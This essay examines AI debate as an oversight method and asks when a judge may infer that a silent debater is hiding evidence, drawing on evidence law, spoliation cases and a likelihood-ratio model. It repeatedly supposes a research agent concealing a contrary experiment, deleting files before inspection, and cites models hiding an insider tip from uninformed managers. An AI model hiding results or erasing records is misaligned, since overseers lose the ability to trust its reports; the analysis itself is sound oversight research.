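# Proving that an AI debater holds evidence before drawing conclusions from its silence

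## AI debate and the problem of withheld evidence

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check themselves. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The judge is a person, or a model trained to predict what a person would decide. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that if a system could win only by telling the truth while its opponent challenged it, it would learn to tell the truth.

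A judge who notices that an AI debater has kept quiet about something important may be tempted to hold the silence against it. Courts sometimes do this to litigants by drawing an adverse inference, which means concluding that evidence a party did not produce would have hurt that party. But courts first want proof of possession, which means proof that the evidence existed and that the party had it. A litigant's files leave traces, and other people can often confirm what was in them. It is much harder to establish what evidence an AI system has, or who could confirm it.

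### The protocol and the honesty claim

In a debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "prefer the debater who said the most useful true thing". Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

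Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument rather than listing every consideration for and against each place, and they stop when one of them has nothing left that could change the judge's mind.

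AI debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question, but an example from arithmetic shows why someone might believe it. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous limit, and how many of them fall in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debater splits that half in two, and so on, until a single number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime. For a limit a thousand binary digits long, this takes about a thousand steps, while counting directly would mean going through about 2^1000 numbers.

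The general form of a two-move debate is

$$\exists x\, \forall y:\ H(q, x, y) = 1$$

where q is the question, x the first debater's statement, y the opponent's reply, and H the judge, treated as a quick procedure that returns 1 when the first debater wins. The first debater can force a win exactly when some x survives every possible y. With more rounds, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since real judges are people and real debaters have limits.

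"AI safety via debate" describes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two AI players saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels that the players revealed one at a time. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one that it had to name in advance. Given six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time.

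### Evidence that only one side has

In each of these cases the opponent can point to evidence. Anyone can test a number for primality, and both players in the digit game see the image and cannot lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues acknowledge how much they rely on this, writing that it is impossible to debate usefully whether a coin landed heads or tails "if the coin is never revealed". In the formula, the judge H works only from q, x and y, so if the deciding evidence never enters the debate, H gives the same verdict whether x is true or false.

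The same paper describes a case where a debater's silence is conclusive. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal one pixel during the whole debate. If one debater falsely says that a certain pixel is green, the other can win immediately by revealing it. Irving and colleagues therefore count a failure to reveal it as an admission that the pixel is green. This inference from silence is sound because the rules guarantee everything a court would ask about, namely that the photograph exists, that the silent debater has seen it, and that this debater can still reveal a pixel. Without those guarantees, the judge would not know whether the debater could have answered.

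Most experiments on AI debate ensure that both debaters have the evidence. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, both debaters read the source text and only the judge does not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) shows what happens without an informed opponent. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, after listening either to two people who had read the story or to a single "consultant", who might be defending the wrong answer. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Of the mistakes in consultancies, 52% involved key evidence that the judge never got out of a dishonest consultant. GPT-4, which also took part, did no better in debate than as a consultant, partly because it quoted so little useful evidence. When only one debater holds a piece of evidence,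 the judge is in the same position as in a consultancy with respect to that evidence.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies a judge who wants to favour the side with more supporting arguments available. Let r be the smallest number of arguments that the deserving side can have, divided by the largest number that the other side can have. If the debaters can see each other's available arguments, some judging rule has an error that falls faster than 1/r^k for every k. If each sees only its own, the best general guarantee is an error proportional to 1/r, which falls far more slowly as r grows. Even this is a mild version of the problem. In the paper's main example, two economists each pick historical cases that support their own side, and a case that would embarrass the economist who knows about it never comes up.

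Giving both debaters the same information would only partly solve the problem. Irving and colleagues recommend using the same weights on both sides (the numbers, set during training, that store what a model has learned). They also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activity from earlier turns, which would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". An opponent might therefore know about a lie but have nothing to show the judge. Identical weights also give both copies only the knowledge learned in training, which doesn't include what one copy later did in a laboratory.

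### A catalyst and two charges

People have proposed using debate to train AI systems that do research. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI company that leaves a research agent to work in a sealed datacentre for perhaps twelve hours. The agent replaces a week or two of human labour and returns something like a research paper. They worry that it might produce false results, so they propose using debate to train it not to. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which presents a newer debate protocol, also uses a research agent as its motivating example.

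Suppose such an agent works in chemistry and defends the claim "the new catalyst outperforms the old one". Its opponent makes two charges. The first, the unreported run, is that the agent ran an experiment that contradicted the claim and left it out of its report. The second, the remembered retraction, is that the agent knows from its training that a journal retracted the method it used to compare the catalysts. The agent may ignore the charges or deny them, but either way it gives the judge no experiment and no retraction notice.

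The honesty claim now fails whether or not the agent hid a contrary run. If it did, its denial is a lie that the opponent can't refute. If it didn't, the charge is false, but the agent can't prove that an experiment never took place. A retraction notice, by contrast, is usually public, and an opponent who can quote it will damage the agent's case whether or not the agent knew of the retraction, though the notice can't show that the agent knew.

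Cryptography helps with part of this. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) describe the honesty of one of the two debaters as a strong assumption, and they construct a way to check an AI system's output without an opponent. In their method, whoever supplies an outside fact, such as the laboratory that runs a test, attaches a digital signature that anyone can verify. Signed results would stop the agent from inventing a good run, but would not by themselves reveal a bad run that the agent never shows to anyone.

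### Three explanations of the same silence

The agent may have produced nothing because it is hiding an item it has. For example, it may have read a results file that contains the contrary run, or it may recall the retraction whenever it considers the method, and leave the item out because disclosing it would lose the debate.

A debater may also hold relevant information but be unable to bring it up. An agent may be able to open thousands of files but have no indication that it should look for the one containing the results. A model may have learned a fact in training but fail to recall it when the question comes in an unfamiliar form.

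Or the agent has nothing. It never ran the experiment, and no retraction notice was in its training data.

An agent withholds evidence when it possesses and controls a relevant item but does not produce it. An AI system possesses information that is in its weights, in the text it is currently working from, or in a store it can read. It controls an item if it can produce the item when asked. An agent that possesses information about a retraction but cannot recall it is not withholding, because it lacks control, and an adverse inference would penalize it for poor recall. An agent that never ran an experiment is not withholding either, because it has no results to possess or control, and under an adverse inference it would lose the debate for not producing evidence that doesn't exist.

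The judge cannot tell these three agents apart by reading the debate, because any of them could naturally write "I know of no contrary run." Heckett and Conitzer build something similar into their mathematics by giving each side a default move that is available whatever the facts are. They suggest thinking of this move as doing nothing.

The judge also can't simply treat professed ignorance as suspicious. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and argues successfully that the ignorance is justified, since otherwise debaters would bluff on questions too hard for them. If a debater falsely claims ignorance, the opponent can win by showing that the question has an answer. This safeguard works for a question about holiday destinations, but not when the evidence is a results file that the opponent has never seen.

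### What AI debate has borrowed from evidence law

In *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, O'Keefe suggests that AI debate can learn from courts, which have spent centuries managing arguments in front of people who know less than the parties do. The comparison is about admissibility, or which evidence the judge or jury deciding the facts may hear. American courts admit relevant evidence by default but make exceptions, many of them because human fact-finders are fallible. For instance, Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a court exclude relevant evidence when the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. O'Keefe proposes that developers could train debaters not to make the kinds of arguments that have caused trouble in court, or have a mediator remove those arguments before the judge sees them.

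All of this concerns evidence that somebody has offered, and O'Keefe doesn't address missing evidence. Discovery, the procedure by which each side in a lawsuit obtains relevant material from the other before trial, comes up only once, briefly, in the comments under O'Keefe's post.

As of December 2026, no later proposal appears to bring either discovery or adverse inference into AI debate, though several works come near it. Michael and colleagues compare debate with litigation and mention the complaint that advocates keep evidence secret to ambush each other at trial. They address unequal access by using the same model on both sides, which does not reveal a run that a debater leaves unreported. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, recommends a rule from competitive debating that bans new arguments in the closing speeches, so that a critic cannot save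 its best point for the last turn. The rule does not address a critic that never discloses its evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) covers obtaining evidence from a party that controls it, but in lawsuits over AI, where the ordinary rules of court already apply.

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the debate rules they used at OpenAI in late 2019. The nearest thing to an adverse inference is the rule that if a debate ends early because no disputed objection remains, the judge should assume there was no obvious further objection that the judge would have accepted. The silence here is about arguments, which either debater could have raised because both have the same physics puzzle in front of them, although the inference can still fail when an argument contains a flaw that neither can find. The team wanted puzzles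 that debaters could answer by understanding the problem, and it had trouble with one about slinkies, where clear video showed what happens but nobody could find a compelling explanation. The claim about the catalyst is much closer to the slinky puzzle than to the others, since it depends on what happened in the laboratory and on whether the agent has reported all of it.

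## What courts require before inferring from missing evidence

Litigants often accuse each other of hiding or destroying documents, so courts have had to decide when to give such accusations weight. American courts generally require proof that a party had the evidence before they draw an adverse inference against it. English courts and international arbitrators ask similar questions but leave more to judgment.

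### Existence, possession and control

In New York, a party that wants the jury told it may hold a missing document against an opponent must first make a prima facie showing, which means offering enough evidence to stand unless the other side answers it. According to the New York Appellate Division in *Wilkie v. New York City Health and Hospitals Corporation* (2000), the party must show that the document "actually exists", that the opponent controls it, and that the opponent has no reasonable explanation for failing to produce it. The plaintiffs in that malpractice case argued that the judge should have given the instruction because the defendant had not produced two CAT scans. They had not established that the defendant controlled the scans, so the court upheld the verdict against them.

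Each condition can fail separately. Perhaps nobody ever took a scan. Perhaps another clinic took one and kept the only copy, so the defendant cannot produce it. Or perhaps the defendant had the scan and lost it in a fire.

Possession and control usually go together, but a litigant can control a document without having it. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*, describes a company that went through bankruptcy and split in two. One successor inherited a lawsuit and the other inherited the documents, many of which it then lost in a computer upgrade. The court drew an adverse inference against the successor facing the lawsuit, partly because its agreement with the other successor gave it access to the files. In another case, a woman's husband destroyed a hard drive containing relevant evidence, and the court penalised her because it didn't believe he had acted without her knowledge.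 A litigant can also have evidence without controlling it, as when a company has a backup tape that none of its machines can read.

Michigan adds a condition about the other side's access. According to Michigan Courts' *Missing Physical Evidence*, a guide for judges, a jury may draw an adverse inference only if the party controlled the evidence, could have produced it, and has no reasonable excuse for not doing so. The evidence must also be material, do more than repeat other evidence, and be something the opponent could not get just as easily. In the case that established this test, the defendant offered evidence that it had disposed of the missing material as a routine business practice. The Michigan Supreme Court held that the trial judge erred by telling jurors they could draw the inference without adding that they should not if they accepted this excuse.

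Under Michigan's test, a judge could not draw an adverse inference from the agent's failure to produce the retraction notice in the catalyst example, because the agent's opponent can look up the notice just as easily.

US federal courts have a separate rule for electronic records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, as amended in 2015. A court first asks whether a party lost electronic information that it should have kept for the lawsuit, whether the loss happened because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and whether further discovery can restore or replace it. If copies of missing emails turn up on someone else's server, the emails aren't lost and the rule offers no remedy. If the emails can't be restored or replaced and their loss harms the other side, the court may take measures to remedy the harm, such as letting the parties present evidence about the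 loss. It may presume that the emails were unfavourable only if it finds that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. The rule doesn't list existence as a separate condition, but judges require it because information must have existed to be lost.

### The wiped laptop

In *HCC Insurance Holdings, Inc. v. Flowers* (2017), the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia had to decide how to treat a party that had behaved suspiciously when nobody could show what it had destroyed. Valda Flowers had left an insurer in the HCC group and gone into business with a competitor. HCC sued, claiming that she had taken its trade secrets. In the ten days before she resigned, she had moved 8,683 emails to her own drive on the company network and copied about 500 underwriting documents to her work computer. The night before she left, she deleted more than 500 such documents from that computer.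 She did all of this on HCC's equipment.

On August 27, 2015, HCC told Flowers in writing to preserve her devices. On September 20, four days after HCC sued, her husband, who had worked in IT for 35 years, plugged a thumb drive into her personal laptop, removed it and threw it away. On September 21, the court ordered Flowers to produce the laptop for a neutral forensic examiner. On September 22, her husband ran CCleaner, a program that can wipe files. Two days later he ran a program that recovers deleted files, which HCC took as a check that the wiping had worked.

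The examiner, chosen by both sides, spent several weeks searching Flowers's computers, storage devices, email and cloud accounts, and found none of HCC's confidential information. HCC's own expert searched the same data and found none either. HCC also subpoenaed Google, Microsoft and Citrix and questioned witnesses under oath. It then asked the court for an adverse inference as a sanction for spoliation, which means destroying evidence or failing to preserve it.

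The judge called the couple's conduct "troubling" and found that Flowers had breached her duty to preserve evidence, but still refused the inference. HCC had to prove that the missing evidence once existed, and it offered only "bare speculation" that any of its data had reached the laptop. It argued that the husband could have moved files through Gmail or Citrix, or by copying the whole hard drive, without leaving a trace on her work computer, but it had no evidence that he did any of these things.

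Running a wiping program may show that someone wanted to remove something, but not that it was a trade secret. Similarly, an AI agent that deletes its temporary files just before an inspection has behaved suspiciously, but its opponent still has to connect those files to an experiment with contrary results.

*HCC v. Flowers* is an imperfect example because the judge also found the husband fairly believable. The laptop dated from 2008 and had crashed that week. CCleaner was running on nearly its default settings, with the options for destroying forensic traces switched off, and HCC had no evidence that the program had removed large numbers of documents. The judge therefore never had to decide whether suspicious timing and an unbelievable explanation could together establish spoliation.

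HCC relied on four earlier cases in which courts had penalised people for destroying data. The Georgia court did not follow them because in each case nobody disputed that the device had held relevant information.

In *Taylor v. Mitre* (2012), a man preparing to sue his employer wiped his work computer, smashed it with a sledgehammer and took it to a landfill. After the court ordered an inspection, he ran a program called Evidence Eliminator on his laptop. The work computer had held his work emails, and he had copied some of its data to the laptop. In *Internmatch v. Nxtbigthing* (2016), a defendant in a trademark dispute testified that a discarded company computer had held documents proving his earlier use of the mark, so his own testimony established that the documents had existed.

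The court in *Southeastern Mechanical Services v. Brody* (2009) required less proof. The defendants had wiped their work BlackBerrys, and the court found it "clear that evidence existed at one time" simply because they had used the phones for work. Flowers's laptop had no such history. The family said it mostly held music and photographs, and no work habit would have put HCC's documents on it.

The case closest to HCC's was *Barrette Outdoor Living v. Michigan Resin Representatives* (2013), where timing did play a large part. A week after the court ordered the defendant to produce his laptop, he used CCleaner to remove 270,000 files. He had also replaced his phone within hours of hearing the allegations against him. He said that Sprint had required him to hand in the old phone and that his new contract was cheaper. Sprint said it had no such requirement, and the new contract cost more.

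### How parties prove that something existed

The simplest proof comes from a custodian, the person or body that keeps a record and can say what it contains or once contained. The defendant in *Internmatch* did this against his own interest. Computers also record how people use them. In *HCC v. Flowers*, the experts used these records to work out which CCleaner options were on and that the thumb drive had been in the laptop for 38 seconds on the second attempt.

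A neutral examiner spares each side from having to trust the other's search, and can also protect secrets. The International Bar Association's *IBA Rules on the Taking of Evidence in International Arbitration* (2020) let a tribunal appoint an independent expert to read a disputed document and report whether the objection to producing it is sound. If it is, the expert doesn't reveal the contents to anyone. A debate judge could use an examiner in the same way when a company doesn't want to disclose an agent's complete files.

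Third parties often hold copies of missing evidence, so HCC subpoenaed email and cloud providers. Third parties can also contradict an excuse for its absence, as Sprint did in *Barrette*.

Proof of routine is weaker, and *Hamilton v. Oswego Community Unit School District 308* (2022), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, shows where it fails. In a heated meeting, the parents of a five-year-old girl accused her school of breaking special education law. The next day, staff sent the girl to the school nurse with a bruise and then reported suspected abuse to the state, which found the allegations unfounded. The parents sued, claiming the report was retaliation.

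The nurse's note for that visit was the only one of hers with an empty comments section. Anyone with access to the system could have edited it, and the school had since changed its software, so the parties could not audit the activity logs to see whether anyone had. The parents suspected that someone had deleted the comments. The nurse couldn't remember typing any, and testified that a note sometimes failed to save if she closed it too soon.

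The judge refused to impose a sanction, citing an earlier decision: "There is no duty to preserve that which does not exist." The parents could only speculate that anyone had ever filled in the comments. Routine is better at proving that some evidence existed than that a particular item did, so the ruling is less harsh than it may seem given the nurse's record. A person who uses a phone for work every day will almost certainly have some work messages on it, but a nurse who nearly always writes comments may still have failed to save them once. The same difficulty arises when a research agent normally reports every run but one entry is blank.

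The school had also lost a photograph of the bruise. Its existence was easy to prove, because the nurse admitted taking it on her own phone and deleting it a few days later. The parents lost on this point too, but because the school had no duty to keep the picture at the time and state investigators had photographs, taken about a day later, that showed the bruise well enough.

*In re CCA Recordings* (2021), a federal case in Kansas summarised by the law firm Sidley, was about whether a computer had ever recorded who watched certain videos. People who had been held at a detention centre claimed that government staff had watched videos of their meetings with their lawyers. Staff could view the videos on one computer, and a government employee had reformatted both of its hard drives during a scheduled upgrade. The petitioners said that the drives had contained metadata showing who had watched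 what, and when.

Nobody disputed that the drives had held some data, but the petitioners had not shown that watching a video on that computer would have created the metadata they described. Their expert expected the software to leave log files and could have tested this, but didn't. The judge therefore refused to find spoliation, noting "the obvious requirement that the evidence must have existed".

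The missing test would have been useful even though the original drives were blank. If playing a video reliably produces a log entry, proving that someone played one also proves that an entry existed. A developer could check a research agent the same way, by giving it a similar task and seeing whether the system records each run. The test would not show that the agent had carried out the disputed experiment.

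Courts have occasionally penalised a party over evidence that was never created. The Michigan Courts guide describes a case in which a plaintiff's experts took a piece of equipment apart without running a test that was essential to their own theory. The test could only be run during disassembly, so the defendants could never run it themselves, and the court treated the omission as a failure to preserve evidence. This differs from punishing someone for not producing a document that never existed, because the equipment was real and the plaintiff's side had it. An agent that uses up the only sample of a catalyst without measuring it would be in a similar position.

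### The English approach

English courts consider many of the same factors but don't use a checklist. In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021), the UK Supreme Court heard the case of a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications. He had applied for more than 30 management and IT jobs within Royal Mail, failed each time, and sued for race discrimination. Royal Mail called two managers as witnesses who understood its recruitment process in general, but nobody who had rejected him. He argued that the employment tribunal should have drawn adverse inferences from the absence of those who had.

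Lord Leggatt, with whom the other four judges agreed, warned against turning "just a matter of ordinary rationality" into a technical legal question. A tribunal should consider whether the missing witness was available, what relevant evidence the witness could reasonably be expected to give, what other evidence there is on the same point, and how much the point matters to the case. These considerations affect each other, and Leggatt thought that no set of legal rules could capture how to weigh them.

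Anyone who says that a tribunal should have drawn an adverse inference must still begin by identifying the precise inference. Efobi's lawyers named two: that the successful candidates were of a different race, and that the recruiters knew his race when they rejected him.

The court rejected the first because a company has no general obligation to call witnesses in case they remember something that helps the other side. Nothing suggested that Royal Mail was trying to withhold information about the successful candidates. As for the second, Efobi had entered his town and country of birth on the application forms, but recruiters had thousands of applications to process, and the tribunal had found no reason to believe that any of them had looked at those entries. The recruiters might have testified that they had looked, but Leggatt saw no justification for inferring this from their absence.

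The Supreme Court was reviewing another tribunal's decision, so Efobi had to show that no reasonable tribunal could have declined to draw the inferences, which is very hard to do. But Leggatt's reasoning goes further, and it applies quite directly to the charge that a model remembers a retraction. The recruiters could have read Efobi's country of birth on a form, but that does not establish that they noticed it. Similarly, a model's training data may contain a retraction notice without the model having retained it.

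The demand for precision would also help a debate judge. "The agent is hiding something" is too vague to check. If the claim is instead that the agent ran the comparison a second time and the new catalyst did worse, everyone knows which record to look for and what the judge would conclude if the agent failed to produce it.

### Requests and refusals in arbitration

Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties agree to use. They can't punish anyone for contempt, so adverse inferences are one of their main ways of dealing with a party that refuses to hand over documents. Many follow the International Bar Association rules, which set out the steps that lead to an adverse inference.

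A party that wants a document must first request it. The party must describe the document, or a narrow category of documents "reasonably believed to exist", explain why it matters, and give reasons for assuming that the other side has it. The other side can produce the document or object, and the tribunal rules on any objection. Loss or destruction is a valid objection if the objecting party shows that it is reasonably likely. Under Article 9, the tribunal may infer that a document would have hurt a party only if that party gave no satisfactory explanation for failing to produce it, and either had not objected to the request in time or had been ordered by the tribunal to produce it. A parallel provision covers testimony and other evidence.

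A reasonable belief is therefore enough to request a document, but not to draw a conclusion from its absence. AI debate could follow the same sequence. The opponent would say which run it suspects and why, and the agent could then produce the results or explain their absence before the judge inferred anything.

Arbitrators who want a fuller test can use five criteria from the lawyer Jeremy Sharpe, which Jun (2023), in *Adverse Inferences as Sanctions in International Arbitration*, explains. All five have to hold:

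- The party asking for the inference has produced all the supporting evidence available to it.
- Its opponent has access to the missing evidence, or should have.
- The inference is reasonable, fits the facts already on record, and has a logical connection to what the missing evidence probably contains.
- The party asking has made a prima facie case.
- The opponent knows, or has reason to know, that it is supposed to produce evidence in reply.

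Jun acknowledges that access can be very hard to prove when a party answers that no such document exists. The tribunal may have no way of telling whether this is true, and has to rely on its experience and the rest of the evidence. *Some Normative Inferences about Inferences in International Arbitration* points out that the logical basis for an adverse inference is strongest when no other reasonable inference is available, so the third criterion is easiest to satisfy in that situation. An AI debater's silence usually leaves at least two other inferences open, namely that it cannot recall the information or that it never had it.

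*Principles of evidence in investor-state arbitration* (Duggal, 2019) describes a dispute in which the company OPIC Karimum sought papers from Venezuela about the drafting of an investment law. The tribunal ordered Venezuela to produce them or confirm in writing that it had made "a thorough and careful search" without finding them. Venezuela gave the confirmation, but the tribunal found its explanations "less than fully convincing". According to the law firm Corrs, in *International arbitration*, the tribunal drew an adverse inference, but the company still lost because the inference fell well short of the direct evidence the company needed to show that Venezuela had intended to consent to arbitration.

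Whether the missing evidence exists matters here as much as it did in Georgia. Duggal cites a World Trade Organization panel that refused to infer anything from South Korea's failure to disclose the terms of certain transactions, because there was no evidence that the transactions had taken place.

When arbitrators do draw an inference, they may keep it narrow. Corrs gives the example of *INA Corporation v. Iran* (1985), a dispute over compensation for shares in an insurance company that Iran had taken over. Iran relied on an audit report that put the company's value below zero. The tribunal ordered Iran to produce the financial documents behind the audit, and Iran refused. The tribunal then gave the audit no weight, but it did not conclude that the company had been worth something.

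Likewise, if the agent cites a comparison of the two catalysts but will not show the measurements behind it, a debate judge could disregard the comparison without concluding that the new catalyst performed worse. The comparison is evidence that the measurements exist, or at least that the agent claims they do, but the judge has no such evidence for an unreported run.

### Does this reward whoever erases most thoroughly?

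HCC complained that Flowers and her husband had used their technical skill to "make it impossible to determine exactly what HCC information they misappropriated". If HCC was right, the requirement to prove that the missing evidence had existed helped the couple. Someone who deletes files but carelessly leaves a list of their names will face an adverse inference, which they would have escaped by deleting the list too. The petitioners in *CCA Recordings* similarly argued that they shouldn't have to show which metadata had been on drives that the government itself had wiped.

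The judge in that case replied that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. The claim that the government overwrote the metadata presupposes that there was metadata to overwrite. A drive that never held the metadata looks the same as one that was perfectly erased, so if an empty drive proved guilt, an innocent party could never answer the charge. Leggatt made a similar point about discrimination claims in *Efobi*. Although the employer usually holds the information about its own motives, he wrote that it would still be too onerous to make an employer disprove a mere assertion.

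Courts can also reply that erasing a device may leave other evidence of what was on it. The man in *Taylor* erased his computer very thoroughly, but he was still penalised because nobody doubted that it had held his work emails. To benefit from the requirement, he would have had to remove all the other signs that he had used the computer for work. The *Judicature* article notes that electronic information often exists in several places, and a single surviving copy may replace what was destroyed.

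International tribunals sometimes accept weaker evidence when one side controls all the sources. The classic case is *Corfu Channel* (1949), in which Britain accused Albania of knowing about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships. The International Court of Justice, as Duggal recounts, held that a state in Britain's position often cannot get direct proof and should have more freedom to rely on circumstantial evidence. Such evidence carries special weight when linked facts lead logically to a single conclusion. The court still required Britain to prove its claim, but was more flexible about the kind of proof. Garnett, in *Demystifying the Burden of Proof in International Arbitration*, finds the same attitude among arbitrators. Investors have asked tribunals to make governments disprove allegations when the governments hold most of the evidence. Tribunals have been reluctant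 to agree, and have instead ordered parties to disclose documents and drawn adverse inferences against those who disobey.

Finally, courts can punish misconduct without deciding what the missing evidence contained. A party that disobeys a discovery order faces penalties under a different part of Rule 37. The judge in *CCA Recordings* refused to find spoliation but was already planning to impose an essentially identical sanction on that basis. Arbitrators can make a party that acts in bad faith pay more of the costs. Even in *Hamilton*, the judge left open whether the parents could raise the blank comments at trial. A debate judge who only names a winner cannot impose anything like a costs order, but developers could penalise an agent for deleting its records without deciding the question about the catalyst.

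These replies answer the objection well in the usual case, where several people hold traces of a document. They are less convincing in *HCC v. Flowers* itself, where the judge found a breach of the duty to preserve but denied the motion for sanctions entirely. The objection is strongest when one party controls every place where a trace could be. A research agent in a sealed datacentre may come close to this, because it runs the experiments, stores the results and writes the report. There may be no phone company or email provider with records that could contradict it, unless someone has arranged beforehand to keep a record that the agent cannot alter.

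## How much silence proves when possession is uncertain

Even without an outside record, a judge can estimate how likely a silent debater is to hold the missing evidence, and how much the silence proves depends mostly on that estimate. In the case of the unreported run, the agent's report doesn't mention a second comparison of the catalysts. The agent may or may not have run one, and if it did, the result either supports its claim or contradicts it.

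### A likelihood ratio for silence

Let q be the probability that the agent holds the result of a second comparison, and d the probability that it would disclose a helpful result if it held one. Assume for now that it never discloses a harmful one.

If a second comparison would contradict the claim, the agent is certain to be silent, because it either has no result or is hiding one. If a second comparison would support the claim, the agent speaks up only when it holds the result and discloses it, which has probability qd. It therefore stays silent with probability 1 − qd. Dividing the first probability of silence by the second gives

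$$\frac{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{helpful})}=\frac{1}{1-qd}$$

This is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The judge multiplies the existing odds of a harmful result by this ratio. The table below assumes that the existing odds are even and that d = 1, which means the agent discloses every helpful result it holds.

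| q | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the result is harmful, after silence | Chance that the agent is hiding a harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 53% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 91% | 82% |

The last column is lower because an agent that never ran a second comparison has no result to hide, even if the comparison would have gone badly. At q = 0.5, silence makes a harmful result twice as likely as a helpful one, yet two out of three silent agents are hiding nothing.

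Silence proves less when d is lower. An agent might overlook a helpful result, fail to recall it, or run out of room in a short statement. If it discloses only half of its helpful results (d = 0.5), the ratio at q = 0.9 falls from 10 to 1.8, and it can't rise above 2 even when the agent is certain to hold the result. In the photograph game from "AI safety via debate", q and d are both 1, so the ratio is infinite and silence amounts to an admission.

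If an agent also discloses harmful results with probability h, the ratio becomes (1 − qh)/(1 − qd). When the agent discloses helpful and harmful results equally often, h = d and the ratio is 1, so the judge learns nothing about the result from its silence. A judge who draws an adverse inference is therefore assuming that the agent discloses helpful results more often than harmful ones.

That seems fair for a debater rewarded only for winning, and there is some evidence that models are more inclined to conceal information when nobody else knows they have it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a test in which two language models, Gemma and Qwen, played a stock trader who had acted on a secret tip about a merger and later had to say whether they had received such information. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points stronger, and Qwen's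 13 points stronger, when the manager reading the answer didn't already know about it. The size of the effect varied with how the scenario was framed. If debaters behave similarly, h will be lowest where possession is hardest to prove.

The formula also uses a single q, which assumes that the agent is equally likely to hold the result whether it is helpful or harmful. This could easily be false. Perhaps agents tend to repeat a comparison when something already looks wrong, so that an agent would hold 90% of the harmful results but only 10% of the helpful ones. A judge who knows only that agents repeat about half of their comparisons would set q at 0.5 and get a ratio of 2. The correct ratio is 1.1, because it depends on how often the agent would have held a helpful result. In this example, proof that the agent ran a second comparison would itself favor a harmful result by nine to one, before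 the judge considered the silence.

### Testing for possession

A judge who starts with a low q needs some way to raise it. Suppose a test detects 90% of the agents that hold a second result and gives a false alarm for 5% of those that don't. If 100 out of 1,000 agents hold a second result, the test flags 90 of them, along with 45 of the other 900. A flagged agent then holds a result with probability 90/135, or two thirds, and the likelihood ratio for its silence rises from 1.1 to 3. If the test doesn't flag an agent, q falls to about 1% and the agent's silence is almost no evidence.

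The ratio is only 3, although the test sounds accurate, because the test raises false alarms on agents with no evidence to hide, which outnumber the others nine to one. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would lift the ratio only to 3.2, whereas cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would lift it to 11. Adding a second test of the same quality would lift it to 37 if the two tests made their mistakes independently, but would help little if they made mistakes on the same agents.

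It also matters who designs the test. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a trial in which a party that discloses one favourable piece of evidence may be withholding another that would overturn it. The opponent can cross-examine, which is an imperfect test of withholding. An opponent who wants to win as often as possible will choose the harshest test that the arbitrator still finds convincing. Failing that test is only just enough to change the arbitrator's mind, so the arbitrator will be wrong about as often as without the test.

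In the model, cross-examination therefore moves errors from one side to the other without reducing them. It also discourages parties from gathering evidence, because they expect to win less often with the evidence they find. If the party's own lawyer may ask further questions afterwards, the arbitrator makes fewer errors with the evidence the parties have gathered, since the extra questions rescue more honest testimony than dishonest, but parties are still discouraged from gathering it. For AI debate, this is a reason to fix the threshold of any possession test beforehand instead of leaving it to the opponent, and to let the agent answer a positive result.

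### Missing results and contrary results

The formula compares a helpful version of an item with a harmful one, so it only works for an item that could have turned out either way. For example, a log might show that a comparison run started at 2 a.m. and finished at 4 a.m., but not record the result. The opponent can then prove that the run took place without knowing what it found. When q is close to 1, the agent's silence is strong evidence that the run went badly, provided the agent could still produce the result and would have disclosed a good one.

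The charge that the agent has a *contrary* run is harder to support with silence, because the charge already specifies the run's result. An agent that never admits to contrary runs is certain to be silent about them whether or not it has one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If agents admit to a fifth of their contrary runs, the ratio is 0.8, and silence counts slightly in the agent's favour.

The opponent would then need separate proof that the agent holds a contrary run, and that proof would leave almost nothing to infer. The insurer in *HCC v. Flowers* had this problem. It alleged that the laptop had held its trade secrets, and evidence of that would have proved most of what it wanted the court to infer.

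An opponent can sometimes get around this by splitting the charge in two. For example, the charge might be that the agent ran the comparison again and the new catalyst did worse. A log might prove that there was a second run, and the judge might then infer that the catalyst did worse from the agent's failure to produce the result.

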